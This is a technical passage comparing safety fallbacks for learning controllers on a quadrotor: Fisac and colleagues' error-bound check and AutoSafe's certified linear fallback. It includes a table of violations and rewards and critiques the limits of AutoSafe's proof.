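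The researchers then tested what happens when the bound is wrong. They allowed for an error of 2 metres per second squared, which was ample for normal flight, and switched on a fan that blew at the quadrotor from the side and slightly upwards. Without the additional check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly because the airflow no longer matched the calculation's assumptions. When the check was on, the quadrotor detected the unexpected force and stayed out of the airflow near the floor.

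The check has weaker support than the rest of the method. Fisac and colleagues derived a version with a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever, but it takes too much computation for many robots. They instead used a faster version that considers only the current state, which they call a useful heuristic. The error bound estimated from data holds with 95% confidence at each state separately, not across all states at once. The method needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows, so it would be far from feasible for a person walking on a prosthetic knee, even if somebody had the equations.

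### Gains certified on a linear model

AutoSafe's fallback is closer to a set of default parameters. Its action is a fixed matrix of gains multiplied by the state, a = F·s. The designers choose F together with a second matrix, P, so that sᵀPs never grows while the fallback is in control. The states where sᵀPs is at most 1 form an ellipsoid, so a plant that starts inside it stays inside. An optimizer searches for the largest such ellipsoid that satisfies the limits on the state and the action.

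In one dimension, the ellipsoid is an interval. On the small plant with a motor limit of 1, k = 1.0 stays within the limit only for |x| up to 1, so this kind of certificate covers only that interval, although the default can recover from almost 5. With k = 0.25, the certificate covers distances up to 4, but the distance shrinks by only 5% a step, and recovery from 4 to 0.1 takes 72 steps, compared with 10 for k = 1.0. The largest certified region may therefore belong to a slow default unless the engineer also requires a minimum speed of recovery.

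The certificate in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* has a weakness that Fisac and colleagues avoid. The paper describes the real plant as a known linear part plus an unknown nonlinear part, but calculates F and P without the nonlinear part. It calls the result an over-approximation, but leaving out the nonlinear part does not limit how large that part can be. The proof therefore covers only the linear model, and how well it carries over to the plant has to be tested.

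The researchers tested two ways of using the same certified fallback on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay inside a box. With hard switching, the fallback takes over completely when sᵀPs reaches 1 − Δ, so a larger Δ means an earlier takeover. AutoSafe mixes the learner's action with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight as the margin shrinks, until it has full control at the takeover point. Halfway to that point, the fallback's weight can be anything from 38% to almost zero, depending on a parameter that the learner adjusts. The results are averages over five training runs of a million steps each.

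| Δ | Violations, hard switching | Violations, AutoSafe | Reward, hard switching | Reward, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6 | 1.0 | 143 | 498 |
| 0.25 | 30.4 | 0.2 | 14 | 564 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 18 | 741 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23 | 694 |

Without a fallback, the same learner averaged 2,437 violations, so even hard switching at Δ = 0.5 removed about 98% of them. There would have been none if the certificate had held for the simulated quadrotor and the fallback had always taken over in time. The remaining violations may come from the missing nonlinear part. Another possible cause is that the controller acts only 50 times a second, so the quadrotor can cross the boundary before the next action, as the small plant does when its trigger is at 4. The paper doesn't separate these causes.

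AutoSafe's headline result of zero violations on the quadrotor also depends on Δ. An appendix gives 0 as the default value, but the zero-violation figures match the row for 0.5. At 0, AutoSafe averaged one violation per training run, which is very few in a million steps, but a proof that covered the actual plant would rule out any violations.

The table also suggests how to combine a proof with testing. The calculation on the linear model gives the shape of the region in which the fallback should work, and test runs show how far inside its edge the fallback has to take over. With hard switching, Δ = 0.5 did not keep this quadrotor safe, but Δ = 0.75 did, at least in five runs. At 0.75, the takeover boundary is half as wide in every direction as the certified ellipsoid, and the learner's reward was only 23, compared with 11 when the fallback flew the whole time.
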